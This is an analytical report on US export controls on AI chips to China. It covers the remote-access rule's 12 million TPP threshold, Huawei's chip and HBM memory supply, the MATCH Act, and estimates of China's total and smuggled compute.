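The threshold equals 758 H100s, a small part of a modern data centre. In Nvidia's newer B300 chips it is 222 chips, or about three racks of 72. The earlier Blackwell racks are slower, and it takes about four of them. Dividing TPP by the length of the numbers gives the combined speed, from which the work done in a year follows:

*12,000,000 trillion ÷ 16 = 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic*

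*7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s × 40% utilisation × 31.5 million seconds = 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP*

A Chinese company that rented just under the threshold for a year could therefore do about 10^25 FLOP of training, roughly the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. In about four months, it could do as much computation as DeepSeek-V3's training used. Training one of the largest models, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take it more than 50 years.

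BIS justifies the control by saying such computing power "can be used for training or running" advanced models. The calculation supports this for models of DeepSeek-V3's size, but 12 million TPP is far too little to train the largest models, so the threshold leaves a wide safety margin for preventing frontier training.

The control applies to inference as well as training, because the only exemption based on the type of work is the one for recommenders. 758 H100s is very little for a public service. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used half of its compute to serve users, which came to one H100e for every 1,200 users. At that ratio, a Chinese company could serve about 900,000 people from one data centre before its supplier needed a licence.

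### Whose compute counts together

The rule's effect depends on how BIS adds up the compute. Its explanation refers to access for "an entity" headquartered in one of the listed countries, which suggests a separate count for each customer. Morrison Foerster describe the threshold as covering compute for such "companies", in the plural, and advise operators to consider separating the capacity that serves them from the rest. That implies one count for all of a data centre's Chinese customers. The two readings give different results when several companies share a site:

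| Chinese companies renting | Count per customer | Count per data centre |
|---|---|---|
| One company, 2,000 H100s at one site | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Ten unrelated companies, 500 H100s each at one site | No licence | Licence needed |
| One company, 700 H100s at each of 20 unlinked sites | No licence | No licence |

Counting per data centre seems more consistent with the rule's purpose. If BIS counted each customer separately, an operator could fill a large site with Chinese tenants, each using just under 758 H100s, and need no licence.

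Under both readings, a company could spread its rentals over many sites. To prevent this, BIS adds together "linked data centers", sites whose networks let them act as one in sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. This definition fits a training run across several locations, where the chips must exchange results throughout.

Inference is harder to classify. A company can put a complete copy of its model at each site and answer each user from a single site, so the sites need not communicate. With 700 H100s at each of 20 sites, it would have 14,000, enough for about 16 million users at OpenAI's ratio. The company would probably use its own software to send each user to the least busy site, which is a form of balancing workloads. But if the sites belong to different owners, the owners may not know about one another, and each could truthfully report that it supplied less than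 12 million TPP.

Public comments are open until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the aggregation method to be major subjects. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may respond by training at home and running inference overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This is plausible because inference is easy to divide among small sites.

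### Five countries and their data centres

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the quantity and whoever the customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence if the supplier meets reporting requirements. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describes the reports as monthly.

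An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The American company still needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. The US government benefits from this arrangement because it can question the American owner and demand its records, but the five countries find it harder to build an industry of their own.

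The effects went beyond Chinese rentals within weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver servers already ordered. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. SemiAnalysis puts the total AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

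Part of this may be temporary, as companies wait to see how BIS handles applications. But under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. This gives their governments a reason to police the data centres and help enforce a limit they had no part in setting.

The rule also requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip they make for an outside designer is a controlled data-centre chip, unless they show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in countries that face a licence requirement. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to order AI chips from TSMC by describing them as something else.

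### Past deals and the politics of enforcement

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", noting that exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for" a company with headquarters in China. That older requirement may affect data centres built before November 2026. If a Malaysian company bought 10,000 chips for its own business and later rented some to a Chinese customer, the opinions of 2009 and 2014 would seem to protect it. But if it bought all 10,000 to fill a contract with one Chinese tenant, a prosecutor could argue that the exporter had shipped them for that tenant and so had needed a licence.

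The law firm Morrison Foerster considers the assertions in the rule about earlier deals significant but open to challenge. An operator that followed BIS's published opinions can reasonably claim that it acted lawfully, and punishing that operator would weaken confidence in BIS's guidance. Banks and suppliers may still avoid any operator with Chinese tenants because of the uncertainty alone.

How strict the limit is will depend on licensing, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review applications case by case and the government can still approve those above 12 million TPP. BIS seems to have been reluctant to issue the rule. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official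 now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the *Wall Street Journal* that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted publication "to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of blocking action on Megaspeed for months.

Johnson reported that the government issued the 132-page rule without prior notice or public comment. A later administration could withdraw it just as quickly. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes two options, making deals with China over technology or enforcing the controls firmly, and says a path between them is more likely. The H200 policy and the remote-access rule, issued ten months apart, have already moved the controls in opposite directions.

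### Data centres in the United States and the bills in Congress

Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad. The new rule applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country, so it doesn't cover a chip shipped from an American warehouse to a data centre in Texas. US authorities could easily inspect such a site, though, and close it in a crisis. Until then, its owner could use it for training or inference without being subject to the 12 million TPP threshold.

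The Remote Access Security Act would address this gap by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology. BIS would no longer have to find a shipment or transfer to regulate, and its authority could extend to chips in the United States. The bill would also make the existing rule easier to defend if a data centre challenged it in court. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026. The Senate had yet to pass it in November, when Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, thought that it or something similar was likely to move forward.

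Members of both chambers of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to deal with smuggling. It would require advanced chips to carry a mechanism that verifies their location, and exporters to tell BIS when they learn that a chip is somewhere it should not be. This would help find chips smuggled from Malaysia to China, but it would do little about rentals, because a rented chip stays where its owner declared it.

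## How many AI chips can China's own factories supply?

China also makes its own AI chips, which US export licences don't cover. The United States can limit their production only indirectly, by withholding the chipmaking machines, memory and foundry services that Chinese companies need. Epoch AI expects 880,000 H100e from Huawei in 2026, but that number depends mainly on how much memory Huawei can get, rather than on how many logic dies Chinese factories can make.

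### From wafers to H100-equivalents

A foundry prints many copies of a logic die on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across and then cuts the wafer up. The compute follows in three steps:

*good dies = wafer starts × dies per wafer × yield*

*chips = good dies ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield*

*compute = chips × H100e per chip*

Wafer starts are the wafers that enter production, and yield is the share of dies that work. Packaging has its own yield because joining dies to memory sometimes fails. The supply of memory also limits the number of chips, and whichever input runs out first sets the total.

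Large dies fail more often because defects land more or less at random on the wafer, and a single one can ruin a die. In the simplest model:

*yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)*

A wafer holds about 143 complete dies of 400 mm². At an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 45% of them work, which gives 64 good dies. The same wafer holds only about 80 complete dies of 665 mm², and 26% of them work, which gives 21. The assumed defect rate is plausible for China. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites yields below 50% at SMIC, China's leading foundry, and 90% at TSMC for the same generation of chips.

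Huawei has used both of these die sizes. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and many of these dies came from TSMC. Its main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each and relies much more on SMIC. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve yield, and the arithmetic supports this. At the assumed defect rate, one wafer supplies dies for 32 Ascend 950s or for 10 or 11 Ascend 910Cs. Each 910C is faster, at about 0.76 H100e compared with 0.5 for the 950, but a wafer of 950s still provides 16 H100e in total, compared with 8 for a wafer of 910Cs.

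An outsider who knows how many wafers a factory processes can still badly misjudge its output without knowing the defect rate. If the true rate were 0.1, a wafer would give 96 good small dies instead of 64, and 41 good large dies instead of 21.

### Logic dies are not the bottleneck

In the SemiAnalysis study *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that SMIC's capacity for its most advanced chips would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these figures conservative.

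If SMIC gave Huawei a third of its 2026 capacity, or 20,000 wafers a month, Huawei would get about 15 million good dies of 400 mm² over the year. If 80% of packages worked, it would have 6.1 million chips, or 3.1 million H100e. This is 3.5 times as much compute as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. The roughly 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would need about 3,500 wafers a month, or 6% of SMIC's advanced capacity.

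SMIC has had commercial reasons to give Huawei's AI chips only a small share of its wafers. SMIC also makes phone processors, whose small dies waste much less of each wafer. Huawei is also building its own factories. According to Patel and colleagues, its spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

Huawei depended on TSMC before SMIC was ready. US rules prohibited supplying Huawei, but the Chinese firm Sophgo ordered dies from TSMC that turned out to match those in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities, and says it followed the rules. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate of more than 2 million dies. Patel and colleagues put the number at 2.9 million, enough for 1.45 million Ascend 910Cs, and expected Huawei to use them up by about the middle of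 2026.

### Huawei's memory supply in 2026

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the company's sources of memory. The table's last column is each number of chips multiplied by that chip's speed.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
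| Ascend 950DT | HBM from Chinese makers | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

Epoch AI puts Huawei's total output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's output would reach only 6% of Nvidia's.

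The HBM shortage does not affect half of Huawei's chips. The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones and laptops, which China's largest memory maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), already produces in large quantities. The chip reads its memory at 1.6 trillion bytes per second, half the rate of the 910C. Huawei therefore sells it for prefill, where slow memory matters less, and saves HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer. The figure of 750,000 comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, so it is more an input to Epoch AI's model than an output.

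Chinese companies bought about 13 million 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM before US controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, which comes to 166 million gigabytes. It estimates that Huawei's chips of late 2024 and 2025 used 122 million, including what was lost in failed packages. The remaining 44 to 45 million would be enough for 280,000 Ascend 910Cs, and HBM smuggled in 2025 would be enough for another 150,000. The stockpile estimate depends heavily on Huawei's assumed share of the purchases. If Huawei had received 70% of the stacks, the stockpile would have been enough for only 150,000 chips, and at 90% it would have been enough for 410,000.

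Smuggling is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI looked at the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of selling restricted memory to China. It treated sales above their usual level as smuggled HBM priced at $15 per gigabyte, and describes the result as highly speculative.

To estimate the supply of Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to it at the end of 2025 and would devote 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Epoch AI assumed that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of the HBM from XMC, a smaller maker. It also assumed that CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of the year and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These two timing assumptions cut the number of chips that Chinese HBM could support in 2026 from almost a million to 240,000.

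More than a third of the year's compute comes from Ascend 910Cs with stockpiled or previously smuggled memory. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, so Huawei will have to replace this part of its output before total output can grow.

### How the 2025 forecasts turned out

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that memory would replace logic as the bottleneck, and that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026. An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so they expected CXMT's output to be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Without more foreign HBM, they wrote, Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026.

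Their forecast for Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's 240,000 chips, although the 950DT version in that estimate needs only 96 gigabytes of memory and the 910C needs 128. Their forecast of the total now looks far too low. They had expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading models and large services. Huawei then designed a chip for the stage of the work that slow memory affects least.

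Both figures are estimates, since Huawei publishes no production count. They also share evidence, because Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for CXMT's capacity. A *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026 gives some outside support. Analysts disagree even about past years. Blablová and Rahman cite 200,000 Ascend 910Bs for 2024, while Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend chips of all types.

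### New evidence on Chinese memory

CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, cites an October Reuters report that only 20% to 30% of the output works, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix, the market leader. CXMT planned to start limited production by the end of the year. In tests, its memory performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. Mass production could follow in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

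At a yield of 25%, CXMT gets little more than a third as much usable memory from each wafer as SK Hynix would. Raising the yield to 50% would double its output without new machines. CXMT also has plenty of ordinary memory production to convert. Patel and colleagues put its total capacity at about 250,000 wafers a month in 2025, but it lacked the equipment to drill vertical connections through memory dies and stack them.

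Other Chinese designers compete with Huawei for the same memory. Cambricon is the most important, and Chinese technology companies such as ByteDance use its chips. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies are set to dominate the domestic AI server market. Alibaba, Baidu and Biren are also increasing production. In September 2026, Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory became more expensive, according to Popa.

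Epoch AI estimates Huawei's share of domestic AI compute at 80%. If that is right, all Chinese designers together would make about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. When HBM is the bottleneck, a new designer mostly takes memory from the others and adds little to the national total.

### Projections to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI also projects what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, leaving out smuggling, the stockpile and chips such as the 950PR. It assumes that CXMT devotes 55,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, while Huawei's share of the memory falls to 65%. In this projection, Huawei's output rises from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to almost a million in 2028, while Nvidia's rises to nearly 100 million.

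| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |

China's memory makers close much of the gap in supply, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. Smuggling HBM on a huge scale would not change the comparison much. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese makers that year, at a cost of over $40 billion, it could produce about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's output.

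The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a model can generate answers. By this measure, Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM equal 300,000 H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028, or 1.4% and 3.2% of Nvidia's output. All 1.5 million chips that Huawei is due to make in 2026 equal about 1.15 million H100s, or 5% to 6% of Nvidia's output. Huawei's production is therefore somewhat more useful for serving users than its H100e total suggests.

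Epoch AI roughly estimated, on optimistic assumptions, that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 if China processed 2 million memory wafers a month and used 30% of them for HBM. The estimate depends heavily on the Ascend 980, for which Huawei has published no specifications. Epoch AI assumed the chip would be eight times as fast as the Ascend 950 in 4-bit arithmetic and have 384 gigabytes of memory.

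Epoch AI estimates that output at 12% to 18% of Nvidia's in 2028. This comparison makes sense for a race to train the largest models, but a government that wants to run a service needs a certain amount of compute, regardless of how much its rival has. Huawei's 2026 production is about half of all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The 2030 scenario would add roughly as much compute in one year as the whole world had at the end of 2025.

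### Older lithography and larger chips

SMIC has no extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. It prints fine circuits with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slower and allows more errors. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own EUV machines in production before 2030.

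Huawei nevertheless plans to make the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times as fast as the Ascend 950. SMIC's next process would increase density by only about 20%, so Huawei has to get most of the improvement by putting more silicon into each chip. If all the rest came from extra silicon, a 970 would need about 3.3 times as much as a 950, or six to seven dies of 400 mm² instead of two. Each chip would be much faster, but each wafer would provide only about 20% more compute. If memory became plentiful, SMIC's wafers could become the bottleneck again.

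In the longer run, Huawei wants to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone processors, and Epoch AI expects the first stacked AI chip in 2030. Stacking makes the yield problem worse because both dies have to work. In Epoch AI's example, a defect rate that leaves 70% of small phone dies usable leaves only 12% of 800 mm² dies. Even if the bonding never failed, about half of the two-die phone processors would work, compared with about 1% of the large two-die chips.

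Huawei will release the training version of its Ascend 960 chip three quarters earlier than planned, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Huawei also admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, so the earlier release does not necessarily mean it will produce more.

### Controls on memory, foundries and machines

Export controls on the inputs to chip production take effect at different speeds. A control on HBM can reduce production as soon as the buyer's stockpile runs out. A control on foundry customers cuts off the supply of finished dies, as long as the foundry can tell who is ordering them. A control on chipmaking machines mostly affects China's future factories, since the machines already installed keep running.

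Stockpiling has weakened all of the export controls. The United States announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China between those dates, enough for 875,000 Ascend 910Cs. That is more Ascend chips than Huawei produced in 2025.

Chinese companies have also stockpiled chipmaking machines. US rules restrict tools for factories that make advanced chips, which Tom's Hardware defines as logic below the 16/14-nanometre generation, working memory (DRAM) below 18 nanometres and flash storage of 128 layers or more. Japan and the Netherlands often adopt matching rules six months later or not at all, according to Patel and colleagues, and in the meantime Chinese buyers order years' worth of equipment. China could also still buy an ASML DUV machine capable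 of 7-nanometre production.

Export controls don't cover some useful tools. LogicFolding requires hybrid bonding, which joins stacked dies through tiny copper pads, and Epoch AI finds that China can import most of the machines for it. Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter.

### The MATCH Act

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) is meant to close the gap between American and allied rules. The bill would ban sales of key chipmaking machines to all of China, except to existing foreign-owned factories. This would make it harder for a front company to order a machine for an ordinary factory and move it to an advanced one. The bill also names CXMT, Huawei, SMIC and two other Chinese chipmakers as companies that need comprehensive controls.

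Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to their companies' products, including those with any American content. The US government could delay the deadline once, by up to 90 days. That would give Chinese buyers up to eight months to stockpile machines, a risk noted in the bill.

The text introduced in April would also stop foreign companies from servicing machines at the covered factories. This would affect equipment China already has, because lithography machines need spare parts and regular maintenance to keep their yield up. Negotiators later softened the clause so that companies such as ASML would need US permission for this work instead of being banned from it, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

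A House committee approved its version of the MATCH Act in April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Days later, Senator Ruben Gallego said the Act was still too broad and might have to wait until 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). If the Act passes, no later president could lift the controls alone (ChinaTalk, *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*).

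The Dutch government insists on deciding for itself what Dutch companies may export. The Dutch parliament warned the US Congress in a letter that the MATCH Act could damage the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

### Do controls speed up Chinese production?

ASML argues that a blockade would speed up China's development of chipmaking equipment, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). China provides about a fifth of ASML's sales, so the company has an obvious interest in arguing this, but some evidence is consistent with its claim. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that Huawei created, has raised $2.8 billion and copies foreign machines. CXMT began making HBM3E within two years of the American controls on HBM. Chinese developers who cannot get enough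 Nvidia chips also have a reason to help Huawei improve its software.

Patel and colleagues reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls and will keep building one whatever the United States sells. Blablová and Rahman note that a Chinese government plan from 2017 already named hardware as one of the country's weaknesses in AI. On this view, selling American chips to China simply helps it while its own production grows. Patel and colleagues also point out that during trade talks, China asked the United States to relax the HBM controls. It would have had little reason to ask if Chinese companies had been close to making enough HBM themselves.

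The argument that export bans push Chinese buyers toward domestic substitutes is stronger for finished chips than for memory or chipmaking machines. Nvidia chips sold in China compete with Huawei's, so banning them gives Huawei customers. Huawei uses imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in its own chips, so a ban on HBM reduces Huawei's output immediately, while the Chinese memory makers that gain from the ban need years to catch up.

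Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. These would equal about 3.8 million H100e, roughly 3 million more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make. Chinese HBM alone will not support a million H100e a year until about 2028, so faster substitution can't make up for the loss before then. But if Huawei reaches 12 million H100e a year in 2030, three months' production would replace what it lost in 2026. Controls could therefore reduce China's compute for the rest of this decade but increase it in the next, if they bring large-scale production forward by enough.

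## How much AI compute does China have, and how sure can anyone be?

Chinese companies and institutions had access to AI compute equal to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips (2.8 million H100e) around the end of 2025, according to two estimates by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Chips from Chinese designers provided about a third of it. The rest came from chips that Chinese users imported legally, smuggled in or rented in foreign data centres. No public register lists these chips, so analysts have to estimate each source separately, and they know least about the chips that export controls are meant to keep from Chinese users.

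### Adding up the supply

Aqib Zakaria, who made one of the two estimates, sorted the chips by how Chinese users had obtained them.

| Source | H100e | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Company filings |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | Earlier estimate for 2024, simulation for 2025 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and sales estimates |
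| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Legal imports are the easiest to estimate because the sellers are listed companies that report their revenue. Apart from the H20s, these imports include about 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s from Nvidia, plus a small number of AMD chips. The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide, whereas it made the later models specifically for China.

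Huawei accounts for 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e made in China, and nine smaller designers account for the rest. Most of the uncertainty in these figures comes from converting Huawei's chips into H100e.

Zakaria used Monte Carlo simulation to estimate both rented chips and chips smuggled in 2025. He gave each unknown quantity a range of plausible values, had a computer draw from those ranges many thousands of times, and took the median result. This method combines uncertainties consistently, but its results are only as reliable as the ranges he chose. While he was working, US prosecutors charged people at the server maker Supermicro with diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. He raised the bottom of one range in response, and his median for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

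For 2024, Zakaria used the median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and counted each chip as one H100e. CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s, which are less than a third as fast as H100s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100e, so Zakaria's figure for that year is probably about 37,000 H100e too high.

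His range for the total has a different problem, which is that its ends, 1.75 million and 4.8 million, are just the sums of the four sources' low ends and high ends. The total would reach either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, a 90% range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. The wider range may still be safer, because it leaves some room for mistakes in the assumptions.

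### Working back from demand

Nick Corvino made ChinaTalk's other estimate without seeing Zakaria's figures. He started from the work that Chinese AI systems do. In his estimate, inference keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. He assumed that chips deployed for inference are busy 55% of the time, which requires 431,000 of them, and added 128,000 for training. That gave a minimum of about 558,000 H100e. He then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use, with the others in transit, awaiting installation, idle between training runs or in reserve:

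*558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.8 million H100e*

The match with the supply count depends on the 20% figure, which Corvino based on conversations and the range other analysts commonly propose. He considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. At 10% the total is 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it is 1.9 million. Near 20%, a change of one percentage point moves the total by about 140,000 H100e.

The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips that are doing anything at a given moment. But his 558,000 already includes 194,000 inference chips waiting for requests, and training chips that he assumes run for only four months of the year. On average, 237,000 chips would be doing inference and about 43,000 would be training, 280,000 in all. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million H100e, half his result of 2.8 million. His result would require only 10%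 of the chips to be in use, which is the bottom of his own range.

The agreement between the two counts is therefore weak confirmation. A supply count of 2 million or 5 million would also have matched a utilisation rate that Corvino thinks plausible. His minimum of 558,000 H100e is more useful because it doesn't depend on the 20% utilisation rate, although it does depend on guesses about how much Chinese companies use AI.

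### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods, one based on chips missing from legitimate supply chains and the other on chips for sale in China.

To estimate the number of missing chips, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and investigative journalism, which came to about 282,000 H100e. It reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undiscovered cases. The resulting estimate was 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

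The adjustment for undiscovered cases matters most. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because the rate for chip smuggling isn't known. The same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling at a detection rate of 10% as at 80%.

Epoch AI estimated the chips on sale by multiplying the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters found about 70 to 100 vendors in 2024. Sales vary widely between vendors, and Epoch AI used a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips per vendor per year. It also assumed that 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors whom reporters could find. The resulting estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

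The two results depend on different guesses and are close enough to support each other, but they are not fully independent because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. Epoch AI's estimate is almost 50% higher than Zakaria's, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's fast Blackwell models. Using Epoch AI's figure in Zakaria's count would raise his total from 2.8 million to about 3.05 million.

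Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged amount. The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 H100e, and the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented chips to Chinese customers, accounts for about 111,000. The evidence on Megaspeed has since become less clear. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that an Nvidia audit in late 2025 found only 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

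If all 50,000 missing chips were in Southeast Asia, the alleged total for smuggled compute would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e. But the total compute available to China might hardly change, because Megaspeed rented its chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, so the missing chips would count as rented instead of smuggled. An analyst who used different reports to estimate smuggled and rented compute could also count the same chips twice.

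Other evidence points to more smuggling than Epoch AI's median estimate. Grunewald cites two people who told The Information that a Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, worth at least $7.5 billion. That would be about half of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI's median estimate gives for all smuggling through 2025. It is unclear how much those shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases.

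Confirmed cases are tiny by comparison. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used government, trade and corporate records to identify 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. The $2.5 billion of hardware in the Supermicro case equals about 141,000 H100e, or roughly $18,000 per H100e. At that price, the 50 shipments come to about 750 H100e. *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Malaysian authorities stopped a single suspicious shipment in October 2026. At the same price, that shipment comes to about 690 H100e. C4ADS considers its own totals almost certainly too low. Public records can prove that smuggling happens, but the minimum they establish is nearly a thousand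 times lower than Epoch AI's median.

Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" after B300 chips turned up in the network of state-owned China Telecom, as Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reported in October. That is fair for Nvidia's worldwide sales, since the 660,000 H100e of smuggled compute is only about 3% of the world's stock, but it is about a third of the compute that Epoch AI thinks is inside China.

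### What mismatched trade statistics can show

When one country exports a server to another, both usually record it, so a large gap between their records can indicate that someone hid where the goods were going. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling.

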